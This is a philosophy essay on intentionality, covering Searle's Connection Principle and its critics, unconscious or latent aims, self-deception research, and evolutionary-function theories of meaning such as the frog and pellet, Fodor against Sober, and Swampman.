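Allen (2001), in *Intentionality*, summarises Davidson's argument that a creature can have a belief only if it has the concept of a belief, and can have that concept only if it can interpret what others say. Davidson defended the first step with an example about surprise. Suppose I believe there is a coin in my pocket, empty the pocket, and find no coin. To be surprised, and not merely startled, I have to realise that my belief was false, so I need the idea of a belief that can be true or false. For the second step, he argued that we get the idea of an objective truth, which may differ from what we think, by communicating with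 others about a world we share. He admitted that he couldn't prove there was no other way to get it, but said he couldn't think of one.

The first step seems weaker than the second. Perhaps I can't think "my belief was wrong" without the concept of belief, but it doesn't follow that I can't be wrong. A rat that presses for sugar water after the experimenters have disconnected the lever is mistaken about what pressing will do, and it adjusts when no sugar water comes. Davidson would say that the rat has only changed its behaviour and that nothing in it was ever true or false. We would then need a reason to deny that the rat's memory of what the lever does can be false, beyond the rat's inability to talk about it.

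Davidson had a second worry, about what exactly an animal believes. In his example, a dog chases a cat, loses sight of it, and barks up the wrong tree. Nothing the dog does seems to show whether it believes that the cat is up that oak or that the cat is up the oldest tree in the garden. These could be the same tree, but a person can believe one without believing the other. Allen considers a similar objection, that we can't say a dog believes a squirrel ran up the tree because our word "squirrel" has associations that mean nothing to a dog, such as that squirrels are related to rats. He answers that we can compare what dogs and people are able to tell apart, and then describe the dog's belief at greater length, leaving out whatever the dog is insensitive to. This won't always give a single precise answer, but our descriptions of other people's beliefs are often imprecise too, and we don't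 conclude that other people have no beliefs.

More broadly, Allen thinks we shouldn't settle such questions by definition. Chemists began with rough signs of gold, such as its colour and density, then compared many samples and revised their idea of gold as they went. He thinks researchers should likewise treat language, which Davidson emphasises, as one respect in which they can compare species.

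Allen also suggests looking for something like Davidson's idea of error in animals that don't speak by asking whether they can distrust how things appear. In one study of vervet monkeys, low-ranking males alone with an infant were less aggressive towards it when they could see its mother watching through clear glass than when she was behind sheet metal or a one-way mirror. But the mother could see through the mirror, and when the experimenters later let her in with the male, her aggression towards him varied with what she had seen. After this had happened a few times, males put in with a one-way mirror spent longer examining it than attending to the infant. They seem to have suspected that somebody might be watching when nobody appeared to be. Allen calls this evidence anecdotal, and the males may simply have learned to associate the mirror with being attacked. Still, somebody could investigate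 Davidson's claim this way without first accepting it.

Susan Hurley gives a different argument against requiring full conceptual abilities. In *Making sense of animals*, she argues that an animal can have reasons for acting that work only in a particular context, such as its dealings with other members of its group. The animal must be able to make mistakes, and its reasons must be somewhat coherent, but it needn't be able to use what it knows for any purpose, as we often can. This fits the experiments rather well, since a rat that treats a lever as a means to sugar water may show no such flexibility when it walks to the bowl.

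Davidson may still have been right that people can do something that rats can't. In Butterfill's example, Tom is driving Ayesha and overtakes recklessly in order to impress her, although he knows that bad driving won't impress her. Tom is irrational by his own standards, which a rat can't be if it never considers whether its actions are reasonable. Butterfill thinks that explanations like Millikan's can't account for this case, because they count only the conditions that normally make an action succeed as the agent's reasons. Anscombe would have disputed his description of it. If Tom really grants that overtaking won't impress Ayesha, then on her test he isn't overtaking in order to impress her, whatever he tells himself.

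Most of what people do is less reflective than this. Someone who sees the last bus about to leave may start running without any idea whether the point is to reach the bus in time or to let the driver see them. Butterfill counts this as purposive, and as the same kind of action as the rat's lever pressing. The angry man could also be shouting to get his way without having considered why shouting should work. But the runner would agree, if asked, that the purpose was to catch the bus, whereas the angry man says that getting his way was not his purpose. Neither Butterfill's distinction nor the experiments with rats can settle whether someone can be wrong about their own purpose.

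## Whether an intention can be unconscious

People can be wrong about their own purposes only if they can have a purpose without being aware of it. Searle describes an apparent example in *The Rediscovery of the Mind*. A hypnotist tells a man to crawl around on the floor after he comes out of his trance. The man wakes, says he may have lost his watch, and starts crawling. In Searle's view, the man unconsciously intends to crawl because the hypnotist told him to, and the reason he gives isn't the real one.

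Searle accepted that there are unconscious intentions, but in *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science* (1990) he argued that an unconscious state has real intentionality only if it could in principle become conscious. He called this the Connection Principle. Other writers think that a goal can organise someone's behaviour even if the person could never become aware of it.

### Searle's argument

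Searle distinguished real intentionality from the "as-if" kind. We can say that water flowing downhill is trying to reach the bottom, but we don't mean it literally, and if we did we would have to count everything as mental. He thought that real intentional states, unlike water, have what he called an *aspectual shape*. We always think about a thing, or want it, in some particular way and not in others. For example, a man can want a glass of water without wanting a glass of H2O, although water is H2O. The rest of the argument goes roughly as follows:

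1. Unconscious beliefs and desires are real intentional states, so they have aspectual shapes too.
2. Nothing the man does can make it the case that he wants water and not H2O, because anything he does to get one also gets him the other. It doesn't help to ask him, because we would still have to settle what he means by the two words.
3. Facts about his neurons aren't enough either. Even if a perfect brain science could tell from a scan that he wanted water, it would need a law connecting that pattern of neurons with that desire. A description of the pattern is not yet a description of the desire.
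4. While a state is unconscious, there is nothing to it except neurons. A man in a dreamless sleep still believes that Denver is the capital of Colorado, but all that is happening in his head is electrical and chemical activity.
5. The only thing that could give the sleeping man's belief an aspectual shape is therefore the capacity of his brain to produce a conscious thought with that shape.

An unconscious belief is thus a bit like a poison that nobody has swallowed, which we still call a poison because of what it can do. Brain damage or repression, for example, may prevent the conscious thought from ever occurring, but Searle held that the brain state still has the capacity to produce it. He called such states "shallow unconscious" and concluded that there are no "deep unconscious" intentional states, meaning ones that are inaccessible to consciousness even in principle.

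On this view, the angry man could have an unconscious desire to make his brother give in. His brain would have to be able to produce the conscious thought that he wants this, even if he is too ashamed ever to think it. If his brain cannot produce that thought, he has no such desire, and his shouting merely has useful effects.

Searle compared his proposal to what Darwin did to explanations of plant behaviour. People used to say that a plant turns its leaves towards the sun because it wants to survive. Biologists replaced this with two other explanations: the leaves turn because the plant secretes varying amounts of the hormone auxin, and plants whose leaves turn are more likely to survive than plants whose leaves don't. Searle called this an inversion of the explanation, because survival had been a goal that caused the turning and is now just an effect of it. According to Searle's *Theory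 of Mind and Darwin's Legacy* (2014), the second explanation specifies the advantage that made selection favour the trait.

Searle wanted psychologists to do the same for the brain. When you ride in a car on a bumpy road, your eyes move in their sockets to compensate for the movements of your head, so the road doesn't seem to jump about as it does in a home movie. Fluid moving in the inner ear sets off signals that pass through the brain stem to the eye muscles, and Searle thought there was no more intention in this than in the turning of a leaf. The process is flexible, and even adjusts if you put on magnifying glasses, so it can seem that you are unconsciously following a rule to keep the image steady. You do intend to watch the road, and the reflex helps you see it, but you aren't following any rule about moving your eyes.

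The comparison explains Searle's proposal but does little to support it. Finding a mechanism doesn't rule out an intention here, just as it didn't in the adaptation-executer argument, so Searle's reason for treating the eye reflex differently from a conscious intention has to come from the argument about aspectual shape.

### Block's and Dennett's replies

Searle considered an objection to his principle. Suppose that everyone who wants water has a certain brain pattern, and that some people have the pattern and look for water but can never become aware of wanting it. Their desire seems to be inaccessible in principle. Searle replied that they do want water, since the pattern can produce a conscious desire, but that something is blocking the desire from becoming conscious.

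The philosopher Ned Block turned this reply against Searle in a commentary published with Searle's article. In some dialects of English, the "ng" in "finger" is hard and the "ng" in "singer" is soft. If you tell speakers of such a dialect that "to bling" means to look under tables, they will call someone who does it a "blinger", with a soft "ng". They can't have memorised this pronunciation, so perhaps they are following an unconscious rule that the sound is soft in words formed from verbs ending in "ng". On Searle's view, this rule would be deep unconscious, and so not mental at all.

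Block then imagined More Conscious People, who have the same brain state as we do when they use the rule, but are aware of using it. By Searle's own reasoning, the rule is accessible to us in principle and something is blocking our access. We could imagine such people for any unconscious process that psychologists propose, so Searle's principle wouldn't rule out any of these processes.

Searle could say that our brains must differ from those of the More Conscious People, since the state makes them aware of the rule but not us. But the people who can't become aware of wanting water must differ from us in the same way, and he still said they wanted water. Unless he can tell a blocked capacity from one that isn't there, we can't use his principle to decide whether the angry man has an unconscious desire.

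Block also argued that "conscious" is ambiguous. In one sense, a state is conscious if we can report it and reason about it. It is hard to see why a state should need this in order to be about something, since two states could be exactly alike except that only one is connected to the parts of the brain that control speech. In another sense, a state is conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. If Searle means this second sense, he has to show that there is nothing it is like to be in the states he excludes, and we can't find this out by asking people. Block's example was an experiment in which people heard a different programme in each ear and attended to only one. They could report little about the other programme except superficial features, such as whether the voice was male or female, but its content influenced how they understood ambiguous sentences in the programme they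 were attending to. Block asked how Searle could be sure that there was nothing it was like to understand the unattended programme.

Searle answered that Block was confusing unconsciousness with inattention. People who drive to work "on automatic pilot" pay little attention to the road but are still conscious of it, or they would crash. This is plausible for driving, but it supports believers in latent aims as much as it supports Searle. If we can be conscious of things at the edge of our attention and later not report them, the angry man may have been dimly conscious of what he wanted when he shouted.

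Dennett (1993), in *Review of Searle, The Rediscovery of the Mind*, questioned the step from aspectual shape to consciousness. He took a state's aspectual shape to be the description under which we appreciate it in consciousness, and saw no good reason why there couldn't be unconscious descriptions too. Block expected most cognitive scientists to say that the brain stores information in something like a language. If it does, it could have different symbols for water and H2O, whether or not the person was aware of either. Searle would ask what makes the first symbol mean water. On Millikan's theory, it means water because of how such symbols have helped the systems that use them, and this history need not involve consciousness.

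Dennett also pointed out that Searle treated consciousness as something a creature either has or lacks. Suppose that researchers find one state in a spider's nervous system that seems to represent where the fly is, another the best route to it, and another the second-best route. On Searle's view, these states are real representations if the spider is conscious, and otherwise it is a mistake to call them that. Searle admitted that he had no idea whether fleas or snails are conscious. So the researchers couldn't tell whether they were making this mistake, even if they knew everything about how the spider catches flies. This makes Searle's principle hard to apply to animals, but it doesn't show that he was wrong.

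Fodor and Lepore, in *What Is The Connection Principle?*, found the principle difficult even to state. They thought it must mean that an unconscious state could itself have been conscious. But becoming conscious often changes what a state does. When a word is on the tip of your tongue, your guesses tend to have the right first letter and number of syllables, so something in your brain is already affecting them. Once you remember the word, you can say it. Fodor and Lepore thought remembering the word might be a different mental event from almost remembering it, rather than the same event with consciousness added.

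They admitted that this objection was technical, but it matters for hidden aims, some of which might work only while they stay hidden. A man who gives to charity to look generous might be embarrassed and stop if he noticed this motive. It isn't clear whether the aim he noticed would be the same one that had been guiding him.

González-Castán (1999), in *The Connection Principle and the Classificatory Scheme of Reality*, criticised Searle from the other side, for accepting unconscious mental states at all. If an unconscious belief is just a brain state that can produce a conscious belief, there seems to be no need to call it a belief. If we did, we might also have to call a seed an unconscious tree. If González-Castán is right, the hypnotised man has only a brain state that could give him a conscious intention, not an unconscious intention. But the brain state is already making him crawl,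 while a seed does nothing that trees do. That seems a good reason to go on calling the brain state an intention.

Searle was probably right that people's behaviour often leaves it unclear exactly what they unconsciously want. The angry man's shouting might serve a desire for his brother to give in, for respect, or for quiet, and these can be hard to tell apart. This is a reason to be cautious about saying which unconscious aim he has, but it doesn't show that he has none.

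### Mistakes that serve a purpose

Some writers avoid the question of consciousness by saying that behaviour shows *algorithmic intent* if it is organised to achieve a goal, whether or not the person is aware of this. The evidence for such intent is that the behaviour, including its apparent mistakes, varies with what would serve the goal.

Suppose someone forgets to carry the one and says that 47 and 25 make 62. They gain nothing by this, and if you point out the mistake, they will probably thank you and correct it. Tired people make more such mistakes, but knowing what they want doesn't help you predict which wrong answer they will give. A father who threatens his son only when patience has failed is different, because his lapses occur when they are useful.

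Here are two harder cases:

- A woman who is embarrassed about how little she knows of baking is making a cake with a friend, who asks why she added so much vanilla. She hears "Did you add the vanilla?" and says yes. A moment later she realises what the question was, but she doesn't correct herself.
- A player finds a loophole in an online game and uses it. When the administrators call this cheating, the player is sincerely outraged. Only afterwards does the player remember having told teammates, on first finding the loophole, not to let the administrators know about it.

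The woman may simply have misheard. Anyone who occasionally mishears questions will sometimes do so at a convenient moment, so we can learn very little from one case. We would want to know whether she mishears awkward questions more often than harmless ones that are equally hard to hear. Even if she does, letting the mistake stand was a separate act, and she seems to have done that knowingly.

The player's case is better evidence, because the warning to the teammates shows that the player once expected the administrators to object. But forgetting is common too, and we would need to know whether the player also forgets things that would be useful to remember. If the player forgets only what is inconvenient to remember, chance is no longer a good explanation.

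The economist Robin Hanson and the writer Kevin Simler argue in *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018) that hidden motives are everywhere. They begin with primates that pick dirt and parasites out of each other's fur. Hygiene explains some of this, but the animals spend more time grooming than hygiene requires, and they mostly groom others instead of themselves. Species that live in larger groups groom more, while species with more fur don't. This makes sense if grooming also builds alliances, since an animal that spends hours on another's fur gives up time it could have used for something else.

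Simler and Hanson's human examples include medicine. They suggest that people seek and provide medical care partly to show that they care about each other, and not only to get well. In a large American experiment that began in the 1970s, families given free health care used much more of it than families who had to pay part of the cost, but on most measures the average person ended up no healthier.

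The pattern in grooming is good evidence about why selection favoured grooming, but a monkey can groom without having a hidden motive. The medical experiment concerns what people do now, but a simpler explanation is that they overestimate how much extra medicine will help them. To show that they have a hidden motive, we would need evidence that they want less medicine when nobody will know about it.

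### Whether skin intends to collect vitamin D

Critics object that algorithmic intent includes too much. People whose ancestors lived far from the equator tend to have light skin, probably in part because it lets them make enough vitamin D in weak sunlight. If "intent" covers anything that serves a goal, light-skinned people would intend to collect vitamin D, though most of them throughout history never heard of vitamins. They also ask over what period the behaviour is supposed to adjust. If the atmosphere changed and these people's distant descendants evolved different skin, would we have to say that they had been trying to get vitamin D all along?

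Defenders reply that we should speak of algorithmic intent only where treating something as having a goal helps us predict what it will do, which is Dennett's condition for taking the intentional stance. Saying that skin wants vitamin D doesn't help us predict anything, because the skin will stay light whether or not its owner is getting enough. But supposing that the angry father wants to be obeyed helps us predict when he will shout and when he will calm down.

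This answer works well for the colour people are born with, but tanning is a harder case. Skin darkens in strong sun, which gives it some protection, so in a sense it does vary with what would serve a goal. Defenders can say that the simple rule "more ultraviolet light produces more pigment" predicts tanning just as well. Tanning also fails Bennett's condition, since one trigger produces one response, whereas someone avoiding sunburn might look for shade or put on a hat.

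When a population evolves darker skin over many generations, selection changes which individuals there are, without any individual adjusting anything. This change is a matter of adaptive function.

Some critics would still prefer to keep the word "intent" for conscious aims. Defenders compare the wider use to calling ice a form of water, which stretches the everyday meaning of "water" and is still true and useful. But we mostly talk about intent in people, and with people it often matters a great deal whether they knew what they were doing. Readers may also forget the word "latent" and take "latent intent" as an accusation of ordinary intent. The term "latent aim" would avoid some of this confusion and fit better with Bratman's and Anscombe's accounts of intention, which leave little room for aims that the person doesn't know about.

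Even a clear pattern wouldn't show that the father represents the result, because a mechanism that triggered anger whenever calm requests failed would produce much the same pattern, at least in the situations it evolved for.

### Self-deception

If people have aims they don't acknowledge, these might also affect what they believe. The psychologist William von Hippel and the biologist Robert Trivers argued in *The Evolution and Psychology of Self-Deception* (2011) that people evolved to deceive themselves because it helped them deceive others. Liars may give themselves away through nervousness, through trying too hard to hide it, or through the effort of keeping a false story straight. People who believe their own story have none of these problems. If others find out the story is false, they also tend to be more forgiving, because they see it as an honest mistake.

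Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele tested this idea in *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019), which reports two experiments with 688 people in total. Participants first did a demanding mental task. The experimenters then told half of them that they could earn money by convincing other people, in a short face-to-face meeting, that they had done better than others. Before the meetings, the participants privately reported how well they thought they had done. Those who knew they would try to persuade someone were significantly more overconfident than the rest.

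The experimenters also tested whether the extra confidence was useful. They gave participants feedback that was only partly reliable, so that some people became more confident than others who had done equally well. In the meetings, the people whose confidence the feedback had raised were more persuasive.

Since chance determined who heard about the money, the prospect of persuading others must have caused the difference in beliefs. It is less clear that people were trying to deceive themselves. Those who expect to argue that they did well will probably start thinking of reasons why they did, and this alone could make them overconfident. Schwardmann and van der Weele later studied debating competitions with Egon Tripodi, in *Self-Persuasion* (2022). The organisers assigned debaters at random to argue for or against a motion, and the debaters came to believe facts that favoured their own side.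 The effect was smaller than in laboratory experiments, but it persisted after an hour of hearing the other side and despite a tenfold increase in the reward for accurate answers. We need not suppose that the debaters were trying to mislead themselves, since their aim of winning changed their beliefs without their intending it.

Philosophers have found intentional self-deception puzzling. If you set out to deceive yourself, it seems you must believe the truth as the deceiver and not believe it as the victim. You would also have to hide your plan from yourself. Davidson and others therefore suggested that the mind has partly separate divisions, one of which can mislead another. Alfred Mele argued instead that people who deceive themselves don't usually intend to. In his example, Sid is in love with his classmate Roz. When she refuses to go out with him and reminds him that she has a boyfriend,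 he takes this as a sign that she is playing hard to get. Sid's wish that she loved him has distorted his view of the evidence, but he never planned this.

Krstić (2025), in *A Functional Analysis of Self-Deception*, thinks that Mele's account makes self-deception too much like a mistake. If I believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia and tell you so, I mislead you but I don't deceive you. On Mele's account, Sid has likewise made a mistake about Roz, though a biased one. Krstić proposes that function, not intention, distinguishes deceiving from merely misleading. Roughly, people deceive themselves if a desire, emotion or interest makes them do something whose function in that situation is to mislead, and they are misled as a result.

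He illustrates this with women in Renaissance Venice who used belladonna extract to widen their pupils and look more beautiful. Modern research suggests that wide pupils are attractive because people's pupils widen when they look at someone they find sexually stimulating. So the women were sending a false signal of sexual interest. They intended to look attractive, and they did so by misleading people, but they couldn't have intended to mislead because they didn't know how it worked. Similarly, a man who fails at his job may know that blaming his boss makes him feel better without realising that it does so by misleading him.

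This account removes the paradoxes, since nobody has to hide a plan from himself. It also allows a completely sincere person's behaviour to be deceptive. But the account now depends on how we find out what the function of blaming the boss is. Krstić takes functions to come from natural selection or something like it. He says it is fairly uncontroversial that the function of rationalising is to mislead, but admits that other cases are less clear, such as a man who ignores signs that his wife doesn't love him. A critic could reply that rationalising was selected for reassuring people, or for defending them in arguments, and that misleading them is only a side effect.

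Krstić also denies that self-deception must benefit the person. He mentions parents who convince themselves that they are to blame for their child's death from leukaemia, a belief that seems only to hurt them. He suggests that selection hasn't yet removed such tendencies, or that society compensates for the harm they do. Either may be true, but neither explains why misleading was ever the function of the parents' behaviour. His account therefore best fits cases like those in the persuasion experiments, where we can see what being misled might be good for.

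### Whether to blame people for latent aims

Gibson argues in *Intention-Sensitivity in the Evolution of Moral Responsibility Judgment* that people have taken account of intentions for as long as they have blamed each other. One reason is that their ancestors could probably already tell intended acts from accidents. Chimpanzees seem able to do this. In one experiment, chimpanzees that had learned that a mark on a box meant there was a reward inside watched someone mark one box on purpose and another by accident, and they tended to choose the one marked on purpose. In another, they were much less likely to get upset when a person offering a grape dropped it than when the person pulled it away.

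The other reason is that knowing people's intentions helps in choosing whom to cooperate with, because what people do on purpose is a better guide to what they will do next than the results alone. If a hunter's spear hits a companion by accident, someone who ignored intentions would avoid hunting with him again and might lose a good partner. A hunter who tried to keep a whole carcass, and shared it only because he couldn't defend it, would seem fair to someone who looked only at the result.

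Gibson cites evidence that people still judge each other in this way. The psychologist Fiery Cushman found that intentions matter most when people judge someone's character. People tend to think that someone who causes harm by accident deserves some punishment but isn't a bad person. They think worse of someone who tries to cause harm and fails, but are less inclined to punish that person. Cushman's participants were Western adults, so the results might reflect their culture, but J. Kiley Hamlin found something similar in babies under a year old. The babies preferred a puppet that had harmed another by accident to one that had tried to cause harm and failed.

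If we care about intentions because they help us to predict behaviour, then latent aims should matter too. A colleague who sincerely forgets every promise that has become inconvenient is as bad a partner as one who breaks promises deliberately, and perhaps worse, because we can't rely on the colleague's own account. That gives us a reason to be careful with such people, but it doesn't follow that they deserve the same blame. Few of us would blame the hypnotised man for crawling on the floor, even if Searle is right that he unconsciously intended to do it, because he had no chance to consider whether he should.

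People can weigh the reasons against what they are doing, and stop, only once they notice the pattern or somebody tells them about it. So it seems fair to blame them less for a latent aim at first, and more once they have had good reason to notice it. We already treat carelessness rather like this, and Gibson notes that accidental harm counts against someone's character when it comes from recklessness or negligence.

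Letting people accuse each other of aims that nobody can observe directly is also dangerous. Sincere denial would no longer be a defence, and we would probably find latent aims more often in our rivals than in our friends. Some defenders of algorithmic intent accept that this would lead to bitter arguments but think we should describe people accurately anyway. Their critics answer that we also choose words for their effect on other people. An accuser should at least be able to say what the accused would have done without the aim, as we can with the arithmetic mistake. If a man's lapses would count against him whether or not they helped him, they give the accusation little support.

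## Whether selection settles what a behaviour is for

A claim about adaptive function, like an accusation of a latent aim, depends on what would have happened otherwise. If anger is for making rivals back down, angry ancestors did better because their rivals backed down, and would have done worse if anger had lacked that effect but kept all its others. Millikan's and Neander's theories of meaning need facts of this kind. But most behaviour has several effects, and some of them may have occurred together throughout its evolution. Dennett thought there is sometimes no deeper fact about which effect a behaviour is for, and Jerry Fodor doubted that selection ever settles the matter.

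### The frog and the pellet

A frog shoots out its tongue at small, dark things that move past it. Most of them are flies, which it eats, but it will also snap at a lead pellet. Philosophers have long disagreed about what the signal from the frog's eye to the mechanism that controls its tongue means. If it means "fly", the frog was wrong about the pellet, but if it means "small, dark, moving thing", the frog was right, even though the pellet isn't food.

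Millikan says the frog's signal means "frog food", because snapping fed earlier frogs only when there was food in front of them, whether or not it was a fly. Neander objected that snapping also did them no good when the fly was infected or a hungry crow stood next to it, so on Millikan's theory the signal should mean something like "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Millikan replied that the frog's eye would then need the function of producing signals that match those conditions, which it can't have because no information about them reaches the eye. The frog can't see whether something is nourishing either, but Millikan could say that small, dark movement is a fairly good sign of food and no sign of whether the food is infected.

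Neander thought the frog's signal is about small, dark, moving things, since selection can't have favoured frogs for a sensitivity that no frog had. On her reading, a frog that snaps at a pellet makes no mistake, but frogs can still make mistakes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a frog with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs. Neander also argued that her reading suits the scientific study of vision, which usually assumes that animals register the surface features of things first.

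Manolo Martínez argues that the signal means something closer to "fly". Small, dark, moving things are often nutritious because they tend to belong to a natural kind whose members share all these features. Nicholas Agar would include everything that mattered in the meaning, so that the signal is about small, dark, moving frog food.

The two sides agree about nearly everything that happened to the frogs. Small, dark movement set off the snap, and food made the snap worthwhile. They disagree about which of these facts gives the signal its meaning, but hardly anyone would deny that the snap is for getting food.

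We can know the whole history of a trait and still be unsure how to state its function. Neander imagined a population of antelopes in which a new form of haemoglobin spread. It took up more oxygen, so the antelopes could move to higher ground, where richer summer pasture made them healthier, so they left more young. Each of these effects helped the new haemoglobin to spread. In Papineau's sense of specific function, the haemoglobin is for taking up oxygen, because that is its most immediate contribution. This is a sensible way to divide the work among an animal's parts, but someone explaining why antelopes live on mountains could reasonably mention the pasture.

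### How far out a purpose reaches

Some ocean bacteria that need to avoid oxygen contain tiny magnets, which line up with the earth's magnetic field and so steer the bacteria down to the oxygen-free sediment on the sea floor. If a bar magnet is held nearby, they may instead swim up into oxygenated water and die. Dretske was looking for a mistake in nature that didn't depend on a mind, and this seemed to be one. It is a mistake if the magnet's function is to indicate where the oxygen-free sediment is. But we can also say that its function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, which it did perfectly.

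This problem differs from the frog's. A fly's darkness and its food value are features of one object, whereas the magnetic field around the bacterium and the sediment below it are two different things, and the bacterium can find the sediment only by means of the field. Dretske asks whether the function involves only the field or extends to the sediment.

Dretske proposed that a state is definitely about the distant thing only if the creature can learn any number of new ways to detect it, because then there is no fixed list of nearby signs that the state could be about instead. Bacteria with a single built-in method don't meet this condition. Animals whose perception is wholly innate don't either, so the condition seems too strict, and Dretske later appears to have dropped it as a general requirement. Neander's rule for seeing a chair rather than the light from it may not help with the bacteria,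 since the sediment has no effect on the magnet. On Millikan's theory the state is presumably about the sediment, because reaching it kept earlier bacteria alive.

Dretske's proposal is useful for understanding temper even if it fails as a general theory. Suppose a man shouts until his brother looks at the floor. He might want the lowered eyes, or he might want the surrender they signal. If he also learns to stop when his brother goes quiet or apologises by letter, we have good reason to think he wants the surrender.

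Pietroski imagines creatures called kimu, who climb hills to see red and so escape their predators, the snorf. Millikan's theory implies that the kimu aim to escape the snorf, and Pietroski objects that this is the wrong aim. Millikan accepts the implication. She points out that a tortoise could think of something as food even though no one can see that a thing is nutritious. Carolyn Price defends Millikan by arguing that escaping the snorf is a better reason to climb a hill than wanting to see something red.

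But a better reason need not be the creature's own. The kimu's eagerness to reach a red flag among the snorf is hard to explain if they are trying to avoid snorf, but easy to explain if they want to see red. By the standards that Heyes and Dickinson applied to rats, this is good evidence about what the kimu want. But Pietroski's story assumes that climbing spread because it helped the kimu avoid snorf, and their eagerness to reach the flag is no evidence against that. The story is a problem for anyone who infers an animal's aim from the function of its behaviour, but not for the claim that the behaviour has a function.

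### Traits that always occur together

Fodor, in *Against Darwinism*, attacked that claim too. Suppose the flies in a frog's pond are all small and dark, and nothing else there is. Then any process that picks out frogs that catch flies also picks out frogs that catch small dark things. But saying that selection favoured frogs *for* catching flies also implies that, if most of the small dark things had been pellets, selection would have favoured catching flies and not catching small dark things. Fodor asked what could make this true, since that situation never arose.

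Fodor could think of only two answers. The first is that somebody chooses with a purpose in mind. Suppose Granny grows zinnias for the market and breeds from those that sell best, which also happen to have the most elaborate roots. She is selecting for price and not for roots, because she cares about price. But nobody chooses frogs as Granny chooses zinnias. Some writers talk as if Mother Nature did, and Fodor replied that "nothing cramps one's causal powers like not existing".

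The second answer is that there are laws of nature about which traits win, and that these laws cover ponds that never existed as well as real ones. Fodor thought it very unlikely that such laws exist. Being green may help an animal on a green background by hiding it from predators, but not if its mates can't find it either. Some creatures do better big and others small. He compared this with getting rich, where there is some explanation of how each rich person became rich but no general theory of getting rich.

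Fodor concluded that there is probably no such thing as selection *for* a trait. He accepted that species evolved from common ancestors, and he thought that biologists could still explain particular cases as historians do when they say that Napoleon lost at Waterloo because the ground was too muddy for a cavalry charge. He and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini later expanded the argument into a book, *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010).

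Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, replied that Fodor had overlooked the simplest answer, which is that "selection for" is a claim about causes. There is selection *of* a trait if creatures with it do better on average than those without it, and selection *for* the trait if having it *causes* them to do better. Hearts that pump also thump, so there was selection of both traits, but if the noise did nothing to help, there was selection only for pumping.

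Sober's best-known illustration is a toy that contains large red balls, medium-sized yellow ones and small green ones. Discs divide the toy into layers, and the holes in each disc are smaller than those in the disc above. When a child shakes the toy, the green balls end up at the bottom. The toy has selected both green balls and small balls, because these are the same balls, but it has selected them for being small. A small red ball would have reached the bottom too, and a large green one would have stayed at the top. Both statements are true because of the way the toy works, although nobody is choosing and the toy may never have contained a small red ball.

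Fodor discussed a version of the toy and accepted that its structure settles what it sorts for. Sober pointed out that Fodor had therefore allowed that something other than a mind or a general law can settle the question. If the holes in a disc can do this, it is hard to see why predators and cold winters can't. Fodor answered that natural selection involves competition, whereas the toy would work the same way with a single marble. He was right about the difference, but it doesn't seem to matter here. A useful trait can't displace anything without competitors, but we can still ask which feature of the animal was useful.

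Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, adds that biologists can often separate traits that normally go together. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini agreed that if whisky with ice makes you tipsy, you can find out which is responsible by trying the whisky alone and then the ice water. Experimenters can do the same with two genes by disabling one, then the other, then both. Nobody can experiment on animals that lived a million years ago, so we may never know which of two traits selection favoured in them, but Fodor argued that there is no fact about which one it favoured.

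Sober also argues that there are general truths about selection. One of his examples comes from the biologist R. A. Fisher. Suppose that a population mates at random, that sons and daughters take the same resources to rear, and that some parents produce only sons and others only daughters. If males outnumber females, there will be selection for producing daughters. This follows because every child has one father and one mother, so the average female has more children than the average male. The rule applies to imaginary populations as well as real ones. Sober concedes that it has little in common with the rules for other traits, but a theory can consist of many such rules.

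These replies don't fully answer Fodor's worry. Sober's distinction excludes effects that made no difference, like the noise of the heart, but it doesn't help us choose between effects that all helped, like the antelopes' oxygen and their pasture. Also, selection depends on what creatures do and what happens to them, and different aims can have the same results. Fodor's example was Jack in the nursery rhyme, who went up the hill for water and broke his crown in a fall that harmed him although he hadn't planned it.

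Suppose some of our ancestors shouted to make their rivals give in, others shouted to hurt their rivals' feelings, and rivals gave in equally often to both. Selection could then have favoured shouting without favouring either aim. It could have favoured one aim over the other only if the two sometimes led to different behaviour. For example, people who wanted to hurt might have gone on shouting after the rival had given in, and lost allies by it. If the two aims never led to different behaviour, we can't learn from the history of anger which of them a person has, and we have to find out from the person.

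### A man with no history

In 1987 Davidson imagined a creature with no evolutionary history. He is standing in a swamp when lightning strikes a dead tree. His body breaks down into its elements and, by coincidence, the tree turns into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, which he called Swampman, walks out of the swamp, seems to recognise Davidson's friends, moves into his house and appears to write philosophy articles. Nobody can tell the difference. Davidson nevertheless denied that Swampman had any thoughts. It couldn't recognise his friends, for example, because it had never encountered them or anything else.

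Davidson's reason was that Swampman had no past of its own. In *On Swampkinds*, Millikan recalls that in 1984 she had imagined a similar double and denied that it had beliefs, hopes or intentions, but her reason was that its *evolutionary* history was wrong. Many people find this conclusion very hard to believe, because if Swampman's brain is doing exactly what Davidson's did, it seems the two must be thinking the same things.

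Millikan thinks this dispute is about more than the word "thinking". We can learn about human beings in general by studying a few of them, because people are copies of earlier people and the same pressures have kept them alike. Swampman is like other people only because he is like Davidson, and he is like Davidson only by accident, so a science of human beings does not cover him. None of his organs has a function, so nothing in him can work well or badly either. She remarks that if his brain would make good soup for a cannibal, then making soup is as much its function as thinking is.

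She also argues that Swampman's present abilities don't settle what his thoughts are about. Davidson's wife might normally prompt a certain thought of his, but seeing her sister in the garden might prompt it too. We would need some reason to say that the thought is about the wife and that he has mistaken the sister for her. The usual reason is that the thought came from dealings with the wife, and Swampman has had no dealings with anyone.

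Neander thought that Swampman misleads us because he looks so well designed. In nature, anything as intricate as an eye is the product of selection, so we are used to inferring functions from appearances. That inference fails when the appearance is an accident. She and Millikan compared our intuitions about Swampman with those of people in 1700, who could easily have imagined water that wasn't H2O, even though such a thing is impossible. In the same way, we can imagine Swampman thinking, but thought may turn out to depend on history.

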